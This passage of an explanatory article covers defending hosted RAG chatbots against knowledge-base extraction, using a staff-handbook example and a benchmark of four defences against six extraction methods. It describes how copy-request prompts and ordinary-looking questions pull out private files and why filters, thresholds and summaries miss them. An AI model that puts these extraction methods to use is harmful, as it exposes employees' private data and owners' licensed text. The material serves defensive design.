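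Removing the tool barely affects a handbook bot that explains leave rules, but a bot that draws charts from spreadsheets loses its main function. A builder who needs the tool can attach a spreadsheet that contains only the figures users may see, so downloading the file exposes nothing else.

### Limiting retrieval and questions

Limits on retrieval and questions slow down people who try to collect a whole knowledge base. If the staff-handbook bot returns four chunks per question and allows each employee 20 questions a day, an employee can retrieve at most 80 chunks a day. Collecting all 1,000 would take one employee at least 13 days, and much longer with repeated chunks.

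The same limit barely protects the disciplinary notes, because someone could retrieve them with 13 well-aimed questions on the first morning. Several people can also get around the limit by splitting the questions among themselves, or one person can open several accounts on a public platform.

Strict limits also affect honest users. A new manager may well have more than 20 questions in the first week. Returning two chunks per question instead of four would halve the amount of text that could leak, but it would make answers worse when the relevant rules are in three different places.

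OWASP also recommends keeping detailed, unalterable logs of what the search retrieves. Logs don't prevent a leak, but they can show the personnel office that one account has retrieved every disciplinary case in an hour. The logs need protection too, because they may reveal which employees have asked about pregnancy, illness or how to make a complaint.

### Checking the reply

Software can also inspect each reply before the user sees it. OWASP prefers such an independent check to an instruction in the system prompt, and the Quarkslab tester recommended one.

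A check that blocks any reply containing 30 consecutive words from a knowledge file would prevent a tutoring bot from reciting a textbook, but it would miss a summary, a translation or the words "Priya earns £47,000". If the office set the check to block every figure in pounds, it would catch Priya's salary but also block the average salary for each grade.

A second model can judge a reply by its meaning, which lets it catch some paraphrases. This protection still depends on a model's judgement, although users can't address the second model directly. A check on replies also has to account for who is asking, because a salary that Priya's manager is allowed to see would be a leak if the new employee saw it.

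Such checks make the bot slower. Chatbots usually show a reply as they write it, but software can't judge a complete reply until the model has finished. The checks also raise false alarms. With PromptKeeper, the reply checker that Yang and colleagues tested, these were frequent enough to make answers noticeably worse.

### Four defences against six extraction methods

At KDD 2026, a data mining conference, Qi, Sahu and colleagues presented tests of four defences against six methods of extracting a knowledge base. The four knowledge bases they used contained medical questions and answers, Enron's emails, Harry Potter material, and Pokémon entries. Five of the methods used instructions telling the bot to copy what it had retrieved. The sixth, from *Silent Leaks*, used only ordinary-looking questions.

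| Defence | How it works | Requests to copy | Ordinary-looking questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking suspicious queries | A model reads each query and rejects those that seem to be after the documents | Blocked most of them | Did not work |
| Similarity threshold | Software discards passages that don't match the query closely enough | Greatly reduced retrieval by queries unrelated to the documents | Had little effect unless the threshold was high |
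| Refusal instruction | The system prompt forbids the model to reveal raw or private text | Reduced copying in most tests | Had little effect |
| Summaries only | The model must summarise the passages and include only what the answer needs | Greatly reduced copying | Reduced the already small amount of copied text |

Only the threshold works without a model's judgement. The benchmark did not include permission checks, so anyone who asked a question could search the whole collection. It therefore compares only the weaker controls.

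#### Why blocking and thresholds miss ordinary questions

A model that screens queries one at a time can recognise a demand to repeat everything in the context, but nothing in a question about asthma treatment would justify rejecting it, even if the same person has already asked 150 others like it. Detecting that pattern would require examining the questions together.

The threshold has a similar weakness. The software scores how closely a passage matches a query, from −1 to 1, and rejects passages that score below the threshold. On the medical texts, queries from two of the methods that used artificial strings of words typically scored around 0.2, because they had little to do with the documents. Queries written in natural language about the collection's subjects scored around 0.4. A threshold of 0.3 therefore removed much of what the artificial queries retrieved but left most of what the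 natural-language queries retrieved.

Raising the threshold to 0.5 or 0.7 brought retrieval close to zero for nearly all the methods, but it also hid many passages that legitimate users needed. An employee's question about leave gets the same score whether the employee wants to take a holiday or copy the policy, so no threshold can block only the second.

With the threshold on, the most productive method retrieved more duplicates. Averaged across the four collections, the share of its retrieved passages that were distinct fell from 60.9% to 24.0%. For ordinary-looking questions, that share rose from 24.5% to 31.3%. The rise doesn't necessarily mean that more text leaked, because the threshold also reduced the total number of passages from which the share is calculated. But the figures provide no evidence that the threshold protected the documents from these questions.

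#### What summaries hide

In the tests on Vietnamese medical texts, requiring summaries cut one method's copying score from 99 to 13 out of 100 and another's from 100 to 4. On Chinese medical conversations, the same two methods' scores fell from 53 to 21 and from 61 to 36.

These scores measure matching words, so they miss facts that a summary states in different words. The model also received about as many different passages as before. Requiring summaries does very little to protect a list of salaries, because even the shortest summary of Priya's entry would include her salary.

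Qi, Sahu and colleagues conclude that no single defence gives complete protection and suggest coordinating defences at several stages. Combining them could stop people who demand copies, but may not help much against ordinary questions, which got through most of these defences for the same reason. Bodea and colleagues also found a gap between the protections that researchers have proposed for RAG and those that are mature.

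### What builders can do and what only the platform can fix

The builder of a hosted bot chooses the files and a few settings, but the platform controls almost everything that happens between the file and the reply.

| Control | The builder's part | The platform's part |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving documents out | Choose which files to attach | Remove deleted files from every index and workspace |
| Replacing passages | Upload an edited or synthetic version | Use only the uploaded version |
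| Permissions | Make separate bots for groups with different rights | Identify each user and search only what that user may read |
| Code tool | Turn it off, or attach only data that users may download | Protect copies of a file as strictly as the original |
| Limits and logs | Ask for them when choosing a platform | Limit searches and questions, and record what the search retrieves |
| Checking replies | Add a check if the bot runs on the builder's own software | Check replies before showing them |
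| Background data | Attach nothing that would do harm if it leaked | Stop sending users' browsers data they don't need |

Shen and colleagues similarly suggest that builders turn off unnecessary tools and add refusal instructions, and that platforms redesign the interfaces that expose file data. Builders could have stopped OpenAI's servers from sending file names and text to users' browsers only by not attaching the files.

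Separate bots are the closest a builder can get to access control on a platform without permission checks. The office can give all staff a bot with the handbook, and give only managers a second bot that also has the disciplinary notes. OWASP similarly advises using several AI agents when tasks need different levels of access, and giving each agent only the permissions it needs. Separate bots become impractical when permissions differ from person to person. If 40 managers are each allowed to see only their own team's pay, the office would need 40 bots.

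Some platforms let a bot fetch data from outside services. On these, the office can keep the salaries on the company's own server and have the server check who is signed in before it returns anything. The bot then never holds the spreadsheet, and the company controls the permissions. A company that builds its own chatbot can apply all the controls in the table, but it also takes on the platform's duties.

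### The cost to ordinary users

Builders attach documents so that a bot can answer more questions. Because these controls often take text away from the model, readers could reasonably object that a safer bot will be less helpful.

Permission checks mostly don't make the bot less useful. The manager gets the same quality of answers as before, and the new employee loses only answers based on text that the employee isn't allowed to read. A stricter refusal instruction can make the bot refuse the manager too. Permission checks do withhold something useful when an employee asks how the company deals with lateness and only the disciplinary notes explain it. The office can solve that by writing a one-page description of the procedure for everyone.

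The objection is much stronger against high similarity thresholds, compulsory summaries and tight limits on questions. These make the bot worse for everyone, including people allowed to read every file. A builder who has already left out or restricted the sensitive files needs these controls less.

The effort put into these controls also has to match the harm a leak would do. It makes sense to label files and maintain permissions for salaries and disciplinary cases, but labelling the draft style guide would probably take the office more time than dealing with a leak of it.

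### What an authorised reader can still copy

Access control limits who can read a text, but not what they do with it afterwards. Priya's manager, who is allowed to see her salary, can still paste it into an email, just as they could copy it from a paper file kept in a locked cabinet.

This matters most when the people who might copy the material are the users. Every student on a chemistry course may use the licensed textbook through the tutoring bot, so a permission check lets them all in. Limits on quotation length and the number of questions can slow copying, but a patient student can still collect the explanations chapter by chapter. The publisher has to rely on the licence to forbid redistribution. A consultant whose bot explains a method to a paying client has a similar problem, because the client can then use the method without the bot.
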